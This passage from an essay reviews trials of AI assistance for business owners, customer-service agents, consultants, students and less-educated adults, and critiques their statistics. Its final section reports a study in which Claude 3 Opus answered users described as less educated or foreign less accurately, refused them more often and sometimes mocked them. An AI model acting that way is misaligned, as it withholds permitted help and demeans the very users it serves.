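About 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones used the adviser at least once. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages and asked about similar topics, such as new business ideas, farming and finances. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from owners' questions whether they were in the weaker or stronger half. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and it did no better with the adviser's answers. The interval for the 49% figure runs from 42% to 58%, so the test could have missed small differences.

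Strong and weak performers did differ in the changes they reported making to their businesses. Among strong performers, owners with the adviser were 10.8 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention AI unprompted. Among weak performers, the difference was only 1.8 points. Strong performers with the adviser also used about 20% more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which the researchers interpret as a sign of changes tailored to the business. One owner began renting out gaming accessories in a cyber café, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

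Among weak performers, 39% of those without the AI adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those with it. Discounts and advertising reduce profits if they don't bring in enough extra sales, so the researchers suggest that weak performers chose generic advice that didn't suit their businesses.

This explanation is plausible, but other figures in Otis and colleagues' online appendix weaken it. Among owners without the adviser, 55% of strong performers mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of weak performers. The adviser raised the weak performers' share to about 53%, still slightly below that of strong performers without it. Discounts and advertising are therefore unlikely to be bad for businesses in general. They may help only businesses with enough customers or high enough margins, or weak performers may have carried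 them out badly, but the word counts do not show which.

The researchers also developed the explanation after seeing the results, and they call the analysis exploratory. In the February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues concluded that weak performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but in the later version they found no such difference in the questions. To look for causes, they had also registered seven sets of survey questions, on topics including management practices and innovation, and found no clear changes in any of them.

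Weak performance may not mean that an owner has poor judgment. Monthly profits before the trial ranged from about 2,650 Kenyan shillings near the bottom to 55,000 near the top. A business may earn little because it is new, badly located or short of cash, and the same advice may help it less even if its owner has good judgment. The trial also followed owners for only two months, so its results would include the cost of a discount or an advertisement but might leave out customers who came later.

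The loss occurred even though the researchers had warned owners that the adviser might give incorrect or unhelpful advice, and had encouraged them to think carefully about what to act on.

### Top agents at Alibaba

The Alibaba experiment ran for four weeks in early 2024 and covered about 2.5 million chats. All 5,940 agents, including the top performers, had less than a year's experience. They could send the assistant's opening suggestions with one click, edit them or ignore them.

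Access to the assistant cut the time agents needed to identify a problem by about 8% and slightly raised customer ratings. It did not change the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, which was 38%. Ni and colleagues suggest this is because the assistant could offer only solutions that Alibaba's rules allowed.

They then divided the agents into fifths by average rating in the four weeks before the trial and estimated the effect of access in each fifth.

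| Agents by earlier rating | Time to identify problem | Length of chat | Average rating | Dissatisfied customers | Customers returning within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | −5.9% | +0.81 | −21.5 points | 0.0 points |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | −1.6% | +0.19 | −5.1 points | −0.1 points |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | −2.3% | +0.08 | −2.1 points | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | +0.3% | −0.02 | +0.7 points | −0.3 points |
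| Highest fifth | −4.0% | +1.3% | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

The highest-rated agents identified problems faster, but their customers were less satisfied and came back slightly more often. All three changes are statistically significant. In the fourth quintile, only the time to identify a problem changed significantly.

Regression to the mean probably exaggerates the changes in ratings among the highest- and lowest-rated agents. The average rating of the highest-rated agents with access fell by 0.16, from 4.01 before the trial to 3.85 during it. If the assistant lowered their average by 0.28, the average for similar agents without it must have risen by about 0.12, even though regression to the mean would tend to lower it.

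The likely cause is the statistical model. Ni and colleagues list adjustments for each agent and each day, but none for how ratings in each fifth would have changed without the assistant. Comparing agents who had access with agents in the same fifth who did not would solve this.

The drift could account for the whole drop in the top fifth's ratings. Before the trial, agents had an average of only about 37 rated chats each, and single ratings varied widely (SD 1.8), so an agent's average could easily be 0.3 points too high or too low by chance. The top fifth started 0.81 points above the average of the five groups. If a fifth of that lead was luck, their ratings would have fallen by 0.16 without the assistant, which matches the observed drop. However, ratings in general seem to have risen slightly during the trial, so the assistant may still have caused a small loss.

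The lowest fifth's rise of 0.80 points is harder to attribute to luck alone. But the effects in the five groups average 0.15, more than three times the overall effect of 0.042, so the lowest fifth probably contributed much less data than the others. Luck affects averages most when they are based on few ratings.

The increase in returning customers is less open to this objection, because the researchers did not sort agents by it. However, the increase is less than one percentage point and is the only significant result among the five groups. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23%.

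### Did the assistant disrupt the best agents' work?

Alibaba's agents handle two or three chats at once, and Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how top agents divide their attention among chats. They estimate that if an agent in the highest fifth went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat, time spent away from a chat while working on others would rise by about 24%, and response times by about 9%. The delays would occur mainly later in a chat, after the assistant had finished making suggestions.

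The share of these agents' customers who return within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points, while the share who return later would hardly change. One would expect this if agents left some conversations before the customer's problem was solved.

Ni and colleagues found little support for two other explanations. The highest-rated agents did not get noticeably different types of problems, and the assistant's diagnoses were about as accurate for them as for the lowest-rated agents. They also did not seem to rely too much on the assistant. They used it less than half as often as the lowest-rated agents, and in a survey, high performers were more skeptical of its suggestions. The highest-rated agents did not spend longer deciding whether to accept its suggestions.

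The evidence for disruption is weak. The increase in overall time away from a chat is significant only at the 10% level, and nobody randomized how agents divided their attention. About half of the top agents' switches led to chats that were just beginning, which might suggest that the assistant drew them toward new customers. But the share was almost the same among agents in the middle and fourth fifths, whose ratings did not fall significantly.

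The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. If the fall in ratings came entirely from using the assistant, using it in every chat would lower a top agent's rating by 1.51 points, for example from 4 to about 2.5. A few suggested sentences at the start of a chat seem unlikely to do that much damage. Dividing an ordinary decline in ratings by a low rate of use would produce a number like this even if the assistant were harmless.

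*Generative AI at Work* (2025), another well-known study of customer service, found large gains for novices, but it was not a randomized trial. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond compared agents providing technical support to businesses who already had an AI assistant with those who would get it later. This comparison can mislead if the agents who got the assistant first were already improving faster than the others.

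According to Ni and colleagues' summary, agents with the assistant solved more problems per hour, and the less skilled and less experienced agents gained most. More skilled agents gained less but were not worse off on this measure. Service quality did not change on average, but it could still have declined among the best agents.

### Consultants given a task the AI got wrong

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that seem equally hard to people but that AI gets wrong. The researchers randomly assigned consultants to tasks on one side of this boundary. On each side, a third worked without AI, a third had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus training materials on how to prompt it.

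About half of the consultants were given 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, ranging from suggesting ideas to drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12% more of the tasks and worked 25% faster. On a ten-point scale, graders gave an average of 4.4 to work done without AI, 5.7 to work done with AI and 5.9 to work by consultants who also had the training.

The researchers report that both halves of the consultants gained, the weaker half most. They compared how consultants performed with AI to how the same consultants had performed on an earlier task without it. Weak performers would tend to improve more than strong ones between two tasks even without AI, so the comparison may exaggerate how much AI narrowed the gap.

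The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 tended to get the problem wrong.

| | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
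| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Persuasiveness and coherence, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Ignoring sampling error, the bounds for yes/no outcomes imply that between 14% and 29% of the consultants would get the answer wrong with GPT-4 but right without it. With the training, the range is 24% to 40%. The training seems to have made matters worse, although the difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level.

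Graders who had not been told the right answer found recommendations from consultants who had AI more persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued could therefore have concluded that AI had improved them.

This is strong evidence that AI can make highly skilled people do worse on a task in their own profession, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The researchers tested only one such task and designed it to mislead the model. Newer models may well solve it, but they will make mistakes on other tasks.

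### Why do weak performers lose in one place and strong ones in another?

The explanation that best fits the Kenyan result is that owners had to choose which advice to follow. Suppose an adviser makes ten suggestions, of which three would raise an owner's profits by 10% and seven would lower them by 5%. The expected change in profit depends on how often the owner picks a good one:

picks at random: 0.30 × 10 − 0.70 × 5 = −0.5%

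picks a good one 80% of the time: 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 5 = +7%

picks a good one 10% of the time: 0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 5 = −3.5%

The last owner does worse than someone choosing at random, perhaps because the harmful suggestions are familiar and easy to carry out. If all ten suggestions were good, every owner would gain. Otis and colleagues argue that earlier experiments mostly used tasks where the AI's suggestions were nearly all good or nearly all bad, so users needed less judgment.

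Alibaba's agents had fewer chances to choose badly because the assistant suggested a solution to one customer's problem and company rules limited what agents could offer. A weak agent could therefore benefit from accepting a suggestion without being good at judging it. In Anand and Idan's study, people's skill in filtering and checking a model's answers mattered more than their grades, which also supports this explanation.

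David Holtz, one of the researchers behind the Kenyan trial, told Columbia Business School that users "need expertise as a complement to AI access". He added that some evidence suggests human coaches can help make up for missing expertise. A trial could test this explanation by having an experienced business owner screen the AI's suggestions for some of the weak performers. Screening should reduce or eliminate the loss if poor choices caused it, but would help less if weak businesses lack the money or customers to benefit from even good advice.

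The consultants' experiment provides the best evidence that the AI's reliability matters, because it assigned consultants to the two kinds of task at random. Differences between people therefore cannot explain why AI helped with one kind of task and did harm with the other. Reliability could also explain part of the Kenyan result if similar advice was less suitable for struggling businesses. It does not explain the pattern at Alibaba, where the assistant's diagnoses were about equally accurate for the lowest- and highest-rated agents.

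Whether AI helps also depends on how well a person would do without it. If an assistant always produces work worth 3.5 points, copying it raises the score of someone who would get 2.5 alone and lowers the score of someone who would get 4. This could explain why, in a law school exam experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, AI greatly helped the weakest students but lowered the performance of stronger ones.

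Copying cannot explain all of the estimated loss at Alibaba, though. The highest-rated agents used the assistant in only 18% of their chats. If the ratings for those chats each fell by half a point, the agents' average rating would fall by 0.09, about a third of the estimated 0.28. Copying should also help weak performers, so it does not explain the Kenyan result unless the adviser's suggestions were worse than what weak owners would have done without them.

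Disrupted routines could explain why some experts work more slowly or less well with AI even when its suggestions are sound. In METR's first trial, the slowdown also seemed worse on tasks that the programmers knew well. Alibaba could test this explanation by randomly limiting some of its top agents to one chat at a time. If the assistant harms top agents' work by disrupting how they switch between customers, it should not harm the work of those limited to one chat.

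The consultants probably made errors because they relied too readily on the AI's answer and did not study the interviews closely enough. Disruption is an unlikely explanation, because they finished faster with AI.

The studies also measure performance in different ways. The Kenyan study sorted owners by revenue and profit, Ni and colleagues sorted agents by customer ratings, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues sorted consultants by their work on a similar task. A person could be weak on one of these measures and strong on another. Employers therefore cannot assume that a tool will harm their weakest staff because struggling businesses in Kenya did worse with a different tool, or that it will help them because Alibaba's lowest-rated agents gained.

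## Which students learn less when given AI?

Students who practice with a chatbot that gives them answers can do worse on a later exam, as a trial in a Turkish high school showed. At the University of Maryland, grades fell in courses that got an AI assistant, and the estimated drop was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to college. But few students opened the assistant, so something else may have lowered the grades. Most other trials found average gains that were larger for some students than for others, which can leave some behind without making them worse off.

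### An AI assistant in Maryland's courses

The University of Maryland wanted to test its AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students, as Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results*. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the trial, which ran in the fall of 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates in subjects ranging from biology to English. The assistant used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew its answers from course materials the instructor selected.

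The researchers randomized instructors, not students. They put the 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, then randomly gave 15 of them the assistant. The table shows the effects of access in the groups whose instructors all taught the same course.

| Outcome | Effect of access |
|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 SD |
| Page views on the course site | −0.37 SD |
| Days active on the course site | −0.51 SD |
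| Participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions | −0.90 SD |

Homework scores did not improve either. Across all courses, grades fell by a smaller estimated 0.29 SD (p < 0.10). If p was between 0.05 and 0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.6 SD to roughly zero. The abstract of the October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the larger estimate.

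The estimated learning loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for other students, both in the full sample and when comparing sections of the same course. The estimates were negative for both groups, unlike in Kenya, where the effects on weak and strong business owners went in opposite directions.

Liu and colleagues' abstract gives no confidence interval for the difference between the two groups, but a rough calculation is possible. If a fifth of the students were first-generation and lost exactly twice as much as the others, an overall loss of 0.29 SD would mean losses of about 0.48 SD for first-generation students and 0.24 SD for the rest. The interval for the difference of 0.24 SD would extend about 0.2 SD on either side, before any adjustment for earlier grades, so the difference would be only just statistically significant. Liu and colleagues also compared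 other student groups and found little evidence that the effects differed, so this one difference could more easily be due to chance.

### Could the assistant lower the grades of students who never used it?

Only about 15% of the students with access used the assistant, and about 40% of those had just one session. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) argues that such large losses are implausible for a tool that so few students used. He also questions whether it was a tutor. By default it answered questions directly, and at the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students toward an answer instead. Liu and colleagues classify about 74% of students' requests as seeking information, explanations or solutions. Fewer than 1% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

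Simple arithmetic supports Bartanen's objection. If the whole fall in grades came from the 15% who used the assistant, their grades would have to drop by 0.29 / 0.15 = 1.9 SD on average, enough to take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom 3%. A few questions to a chatbot around exam time are very unlikely to cause a drop that large.

So if the loss is real, access must also have affected students who never opened the assistant. L O L G O P (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that grades did fall among these students. Perhaps the assistant's presence made AI use seem expected or acceptable, so students relied more on other chatbots. The non-users were not a random sample, but students with the weakest high school grades were generally more likely to use the assistant, so excluding users should raise the average grade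 of those who remain.

The instructors themselves may explain the result better. Some mark more strictly than others, and 15 of them can easily differ from another 15 by chance. Suppose the average grades that instructors give in the same course have an SD of 0.4, measured in SDs of student grades. The gap between two random groups of 15 then has an SD of:

0.4 × √(2/15) = 0.15

If the assistant had no effect, a gap as large as 0.29 SD in either direction would still arise by chance about 5% of the time. Comparing only sections of the same course removes differences between courses, but it leaves fewer instructors, so differences between them are less likely to average out. The fall in participation could also reflect differences between instructors, because students can only take quizzes and join discussions that their instructor has set up.

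Instructors who got the assistant may also have changed how they taught, for example by setting fewer online activities. That would be an effect of access, but the university could prevent it and still keep the assistant. A common exam, marked by people who don't know which students had access, would show whether students learned less or merely got lower grades. Until a trial includes such an exam, the Maryland result is weak evidence that this assistant harmed learning, though it is a good reason to test course assistants before a rollout.

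### Better practice, worse exams

Students who do well with AI's help can do badly once it is removed. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues showed this in the Turkish trial, published in 2025. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a later exercise that simulates the trial, describes its design. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part. The researchers randomly assigned 50 classrooms to practice math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a guarded GPT-4 tutor that gave hints written by teachers, or without AI. Students then took an exam on the same material without help.

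| Tool during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Both tools used the same model, so the difference in results came from the instructions and hints. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students relied on the ordinary chatbot for answers instead of working the problems out. A school that had recorded only practice scores would have concluded that both tools worked very well.

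This trial is the clearest evidence that AI can make students learn less, because it included both versions of the tool and its exam measured what students could do on their own. But the main results are group averages, so they don't show whether weak or strong students lost most. Weak students may be more tempted to ask for answers, but strong students may lose more by skipping practice they would have done well. The guarded tutor's average effect of about zero could also hide gains for some students and losses for others.

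Some experiments with adults show a similar loss. Contractor and Reyes describe one in which software developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another experiment, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones. That result alone doesn't show that the assistant made the junior lawyers worse off.

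In Contractor and Reyes's own trial, however, students with access to AI did better on the test right after studying and were still 0.21 SD ahead a week later, both times without AI. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information.

One reason for the different results may be that both groups in this trial had the same limited time to study. Total learning depends on two things:

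learning = learning per hour × hours studied

Suppose AI raises what a student learns per hour by 15%, but the student then studies 30% less because the homework is done sooner. The student learns 1.15 × 0.70 ≈ 0.81 times as much, a loss of about a fifth. A laboratory session with a fixed time limit would show only the 15% gain. Contractor and Reyes set out to measure learning per hour, so their result doesn't rule out harm to students who use AI to study less.

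They give two more reasons why education experiments are hard to compare. Many test a customized tutor rather than the chatbots students normally use. Others compare AI with a demanding alternative, such as active learning in class.

### Did weaker students gain less?

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report that students with higher grades and SAT scores tended to gain more from AI than those with lower ones, so AI "may widen learning gaps". But each quarter of the class had only about 53 students, so the confidence interval for the effect in any one quarter would extend more than half a standard deviation on either side of the estimate. The introduction to the October version no longer mentions this result.

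Contractor and Reyes also changed how they sorted students by their use of AI. In the July version, they classified 32% of AI users as having the AI do the work for them. In the October version, they classified 9% this way and put another 27% in a new "mixed" group. They also added that the students who had AI do the work scored lower than other AI users on every measure in the second session, but this doesn't show that these students learned less than they would have without AI.

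A much larger trial in Sierra Leone also found bigger gains for stronger students. Zoubin Ghahramani (2026) of Google DeepMind announced the results in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. According to the technical report, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older at 12 government-supported schools. Researchers assigned 24 math classrooms to use Google's Gemini model and 24 to continue as usual. Teachers in the Gemini classrooms used its Guided Learning feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks.

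Access to Gemini raised math scores by 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029). The implied 95% confidence interval is about 0.03 to 0.49, so the average gain could be negligible or very large. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the trial in advance.

*DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT*, a commentary on the trial, reports that most students benefited and that those who started with the strongest math skills benefited most. It mentions no group whose scores fell. The weaker students therefore appear to have fallen behind the stronger ones without being harmed. But if their average gain was small, the true effect on them could still be a loss. Suppose the stronger half gained 0.40 SD and the weaker half 0.12. The interval for the weaker half would probably be at least as wide as the one for all students, so it would include a loss of 0.1 SD.

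The tutor's method might explain why stronger students gained more. About 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions, and only 2% contained a direct solution. A student who knows the basics of fractions can work with such questions, but one who doesn't may get stuck. If so, withholding solutions, which stops students from copying answers, would also limit how much the weakest students gain.

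### Students who lack skill in using AI

Earlier grades may not show which students are at risk. In the trial by Anand and Idan, the benefit of a language model varied with students' skill in using it, but not detectably with their grades (p = 0.59) or prior knowledge (p = 0.2). The 179 participants, mostly engineering undergraduates at Texas A&M University, spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT. The other could use textbooks, videos, help from other students and anything else except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam, and the other group averaged 48%.

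The evidence that the least skilled students did worse with ChatGPT is weak. Anand and Idan report that ChatGPT's effect rose with skill (p < 0.05), but they give no separate estimate for these students.

How they measured skill is also unclear. They list it among the things students rated themselves on before the trial, but later say that they inferred it from behavior and that students never rated it. A self-rating may measure confidence or experience as much as skill. The results are also in doubt because 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only nine dropped out of the group with it.

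Students in the ChatGPT group also couldn't use any other resource. If the chatbot didn't help them, they couldn't turn to a textbook or a friend. Most students still have those options when a university adds an AI tool, so the trial may overstate the harm that poor AI skills would do in an ordinary course.

ChatGPT made beginners' scores more uneven, increasing their standard deviation by about 47%. Anand and Idan randomly gave some of the beginners with ChatGPT a roadmap that listed the essential topics in a recommended study order. They required others to study for an extra hour a day.

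| Beginners with ChatGPT | Average score | SD |
|---|---|---|
| No extra support | 38% | 22 points |
| Roadmap | 45% | 14 points |
| Extra hour a day | 37% | 22 points |

The roadmap seems to have helped mainly low-scoring students. A score one SD below the average was 16% without the roadmap and 31% with it, while a score one SD above the average was about 60% in both cases. The roadmap also appeared to help students with poor AI skills most. More time made no difference, perhaps because students who didn't know what to ask still didn't know when they had longer.

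These comparisons are weak evidence. Anand and Idan don't give the size of each group, but there were four groups of beginners with ChatGPT, including one that studied together. Each group would need about 38 students for a simple comparison of 45% with 38% to reach even the 10% significance level. Four such groups would account for 152 of the 179 participants, leaving too few for everyone else. Either the groups were unequal in size, or the reported result (p between 0.05 and 0.10) depends on statistical adjustments. If the groups had about 15 students each, a difference in spread this large would also arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The roadmap is easy enough to try, but it needs a larger trial.

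### Do safeguards protect students?

The Turkish trial suggests that schools should stop chatbots from giving answers too readily, but another experiment complicates this advice. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to three groups. One group had only a textbook, another also had an AI tutor from the start, and the third got the tutor only after a period of reading on their own.

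Students with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher on average than those without it, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 SD higher than those with restricted access. If the two tutor groups were the same size, the gains were about 0.34 SD with unrestricted access and 0.13 SD with restricted access. The restriction therefore probably reduced students' gains without preventing any average loss.

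The guarded tutor in Turkey changed what help students got, while Fischer and colleagues' restriction changed when they got it. Students in the two trials also used the tools for different purposes. A chatbot that solves a math problem does the work the student needs to practice, but one that explains a textbook paragraph may help the student understand it. A safeguard is likely to help only if it prevents students from skipping work they learn from.

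Struggling students may also ignore an AI tutor that coaches them without giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of one such tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial math sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used it together with Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, similar to the gains from Khan Academy without AI.

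Almost all the students tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days. When students made mistakes during a session, they asked it for help only 17% of the time. Many of their messages were just answers or clicks on suggested questions. The students already needed extra help with math, so the trial is mildly reassuring about harm to weak students. But because it tested the website and the tutor together, it can't show whether adding the tutor helped or harmed them.

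An AI tutor may do more for beginners when exercises are chosen to suit each student. The Hechinger Report describes a study of nearly 800 high school students in Taiwan who learned programming with the same guarded AI tutor. Half got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard, and half got problems that a computer matched to their progress. *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, from the American think tank AEI, reports that the second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam without AI. Beginners and students at less selective schools gained most. Because every student had the AI tutor, the study doesn't show whether beginners would have been better off without one.

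### Does it help if someone checks the material first?

Weak students may also struggle with AI because they can't tell when it is wrong. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call the work of separating good AI output from bad the "judgement burden" and argue that it falls hardest on students who know least about the subject. The weaker business owners in Kenya may have had similar trouble choosing among an AI adviser's suggestions. If a tutor checks the AI's output first, weak students should gain more from it.

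The study covered a first-year economics course at a British university. For the second half of the course, the lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which generates study materials from uploaded documents, to produce podcasts, answers to common questions, and study guides with quizzes. A teaching assistant the students knew checked all the materials, which were labelled as AI-generated and verified. Students had no such materials for the first half, or for either half the year before. Each year had 85 students, and a single final exam covered both halves of the course, with 50 marks for each.

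| | Year before | Year with checked materials | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark, first half (no AI materials) | 35.9 | 34.3 | −1.6 |
| Average mark, second half (AI materials in second year) | 34.1 | 34.9 | +0.7 |
| Students below 30 marks, first half | 6 | 16 | +10 |
| Students below 30 marks, second half | 20 | 9 | −11 |

Dang and Nguyen subtract the change in the first half from the change in the second. This gives an average gain of 2.3 marks and 21 fewer students below 30 marks, an important grade boundary. About three quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth of marks, and the top three fifths hardly changed.

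This was not a randomized trial, and the totals suggest a less favorable reading. The average mark for the whole exam went from 70.0 in the first year to 69.1 in the second, and the number of marks below 30 across both halves went from 26 to 25. The checked materials may have protected weak students in a year when marks would otherwise have fallen throughout. But students may instead have shifted revision time to the half with new materials, raising their marks there and lowering them in the other half.

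Dang and Nguyen point out that if students had shifted their effort, those who did well in one half should have tended to do worse in the other. Instead, the correlation between the two marks rose from 0.28 to 0.48, though the rise could be due to chance. The average gain depends on a few students. Without the five lowest scorers in the second half of the earlier year, the gain shrinks from 2.3 marks to 1.6 and is no longer statistically significant, although marks below 30 are still less common.

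The study also cannot show that checking made the difference, because the same students got both new podcasts and quizzes and a guarantee that these materials were accurate. Quizzes help students remember material whether or not AI wrote them. Dang and Nguyen propose randomly giving students checked or unchecked versions of the same materials and comparing the effects on weak and strong students. Checking would take little time, since the teaching assistant needed only about two and a half hours to produce and check five weeks of material.

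## Are people with little education or weak literacy harmed?

In an experiment in Argentina, people with less schooling gained more from AI than those with more, and neither group did worse on average. But all the participants had finished high school, and the task was to write a business email on a computer. In tests with invented users, some models from 2024 answered the same questions less accurately when the user had less education, which suggests one way AI could fail less educated people. There is very little evidence on people who read poorly.

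### Four traits that studies often merge

Schooling, reading ability, English proficiency and digital skills often go together, but many people are strong in one and weak in another. An engineer who has just moved to London may write poor English, and a retired teacher may read well but never have used a chatbot.

The traits also cause different problems. People who read poorly may not get through a long answer, people with weak English may phrase a question badly, and people who know little about chatbots may not expect them to invent facts. Letting people talk with an assistant by voice would help those who read poorly, but it wouldn't help people spot false answers.

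A lack of schooling can be a person's own or their family's. In Maryland, grades seemed to fall most among first-generation students, who were at university but whose families had not been to college.

### AI and the education gap in Argentina

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, by Guillermo Cruces and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45, grouped by schooling. The 520 people in the low-education group had a high school diploma and had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. The other 654 had completed more than half of a further degree.

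Participants read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or an appliance store. They had to find the cause in a report with text, a figure and a table, then reply with a proposed solution. About half, chosen at random, could ask an assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The table gives scores in standard deviations, with the low-education group's average without AI set to zero.

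| | Low education | High education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score without AI | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Task score with AI | 1.24 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause without AI | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Found the cause with AI | 84% | 88% | 4 points |
| Follow-up score, no AI during task | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Follow-up score, AI during task | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Access to AI closed about three quarters of the gap in task scores between the low- and high-education groups. The 95% interval for the low-education group's gain is 1.07 to 1.41 SD, so an average loss on this task is very unlikely. Some individuals may still have done worse with AI. Ignoring sampling error, the bounds for yes/no outcomes are consistent with up to 16% of the low-education group and up to 12% of the high-education group being people who would have found the cause without AI but not with it.

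Answers to the follow-up questions showed no evidence that using AI had left people with a poorer understanding of the problem. The low-education group still had a small advantage from having used it (interval from just above zero to 0.34 SD). For the high-education group, the interval was −0.09 to 0.23 SD, so a slight loss can't be ruled out.

Some participants asked the assistant for help with most of the task and spent little time on it. They did about as well on the task as heavy users who spent longer, but scored 0.67 SD lower on the follow-up. Compared with people who never had AI, these quick users scored about the same on the follow-up in the low-education group and about 0.2 SD lower in the high-education group. These differences don't show that AI harmed them, because participants chose how much time to spend, and those who hurried might have done badly anyway.

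An earlier experiment in Britain found that AI did not narrow the differences between education groups. In *No Great Equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) encouraged about half of 1,041 working-age adults to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to use AI. Participants improved a rude email, judged two essays on universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult text. Grades rose by 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations, depending on the task, and older people gained less than younger ones. Cruces and colleagues point out that education made no difference to how participants performed without AI, so there was no education gap for AI to close.

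Both experiments used short tasks that AI does well, and participants had all the information they needed. In Argentina, the researchers had loaded the report into the assistant and offered a short tutorial. At work, people have to decide when to use AI, find the right information to give it, and live with the results of its advice. Weaker business owners in Kenya lost money under those conditions. A 20-minute task also can't show what happens to people's skills or pay after months of use.

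### Less accurate answers for users described as less educated

An AI tool could also harm less educated people by giving them worse answers. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this at MIT with three models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's small Llama 3 8B. They asked 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. They began each question with a short biography of an invented user, such as a neuroscientist from Boston or a man from a Russian village who had little schooling and spoke imperfect English.

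All three models answered the misconception questions less accurately for less educated users than when given no biography. MIT News' *Study*, the university's public summary, reports significant drops for all three models on the science questions too, but GPT-4's drop was not significant in the main experiment.

Many of these biographies differed in several ways, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wrote pairs that were nearly identical except for education. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

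| Model and questions | No biography | American, high education | American, low education | Iranian, high education | Iranian, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81 | 80 | 79 | 80 | 80 |
| GPT-4, science | 96 | 95 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78 | 77 | 74 | 77 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 96 | 94 | 92 | 95 | 69 |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44 | 48 | 46 | 48 | 50 |
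| Llama 3, science | 89 | 67 | 74 | 77 | 66 |

Claude's accuracy on science questions fell from 95% to 69% when the user's biography described an Iranian with little education rather than a highly educated one, but only from 94% to 92% when it described an American. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 did much worse on science with any biography, and it did worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one, so low education was not the main cause. Only Claude's results are clear evidence that a user's education matters, and mostly when the user is also foreign.

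Claude also refused less educated foreign users more often. It declined to answer 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% when the question came with no biography. The other two models refused no more than 2% in any group. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 44% of them. In one, Claude replied that a question about ovulation was unrelated to the interests in the user's biography, such as fishing and old cars.

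Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause. Developers train models on ratings from people, and raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. Training may also make models less likely to answer people whom the answer might mislead.

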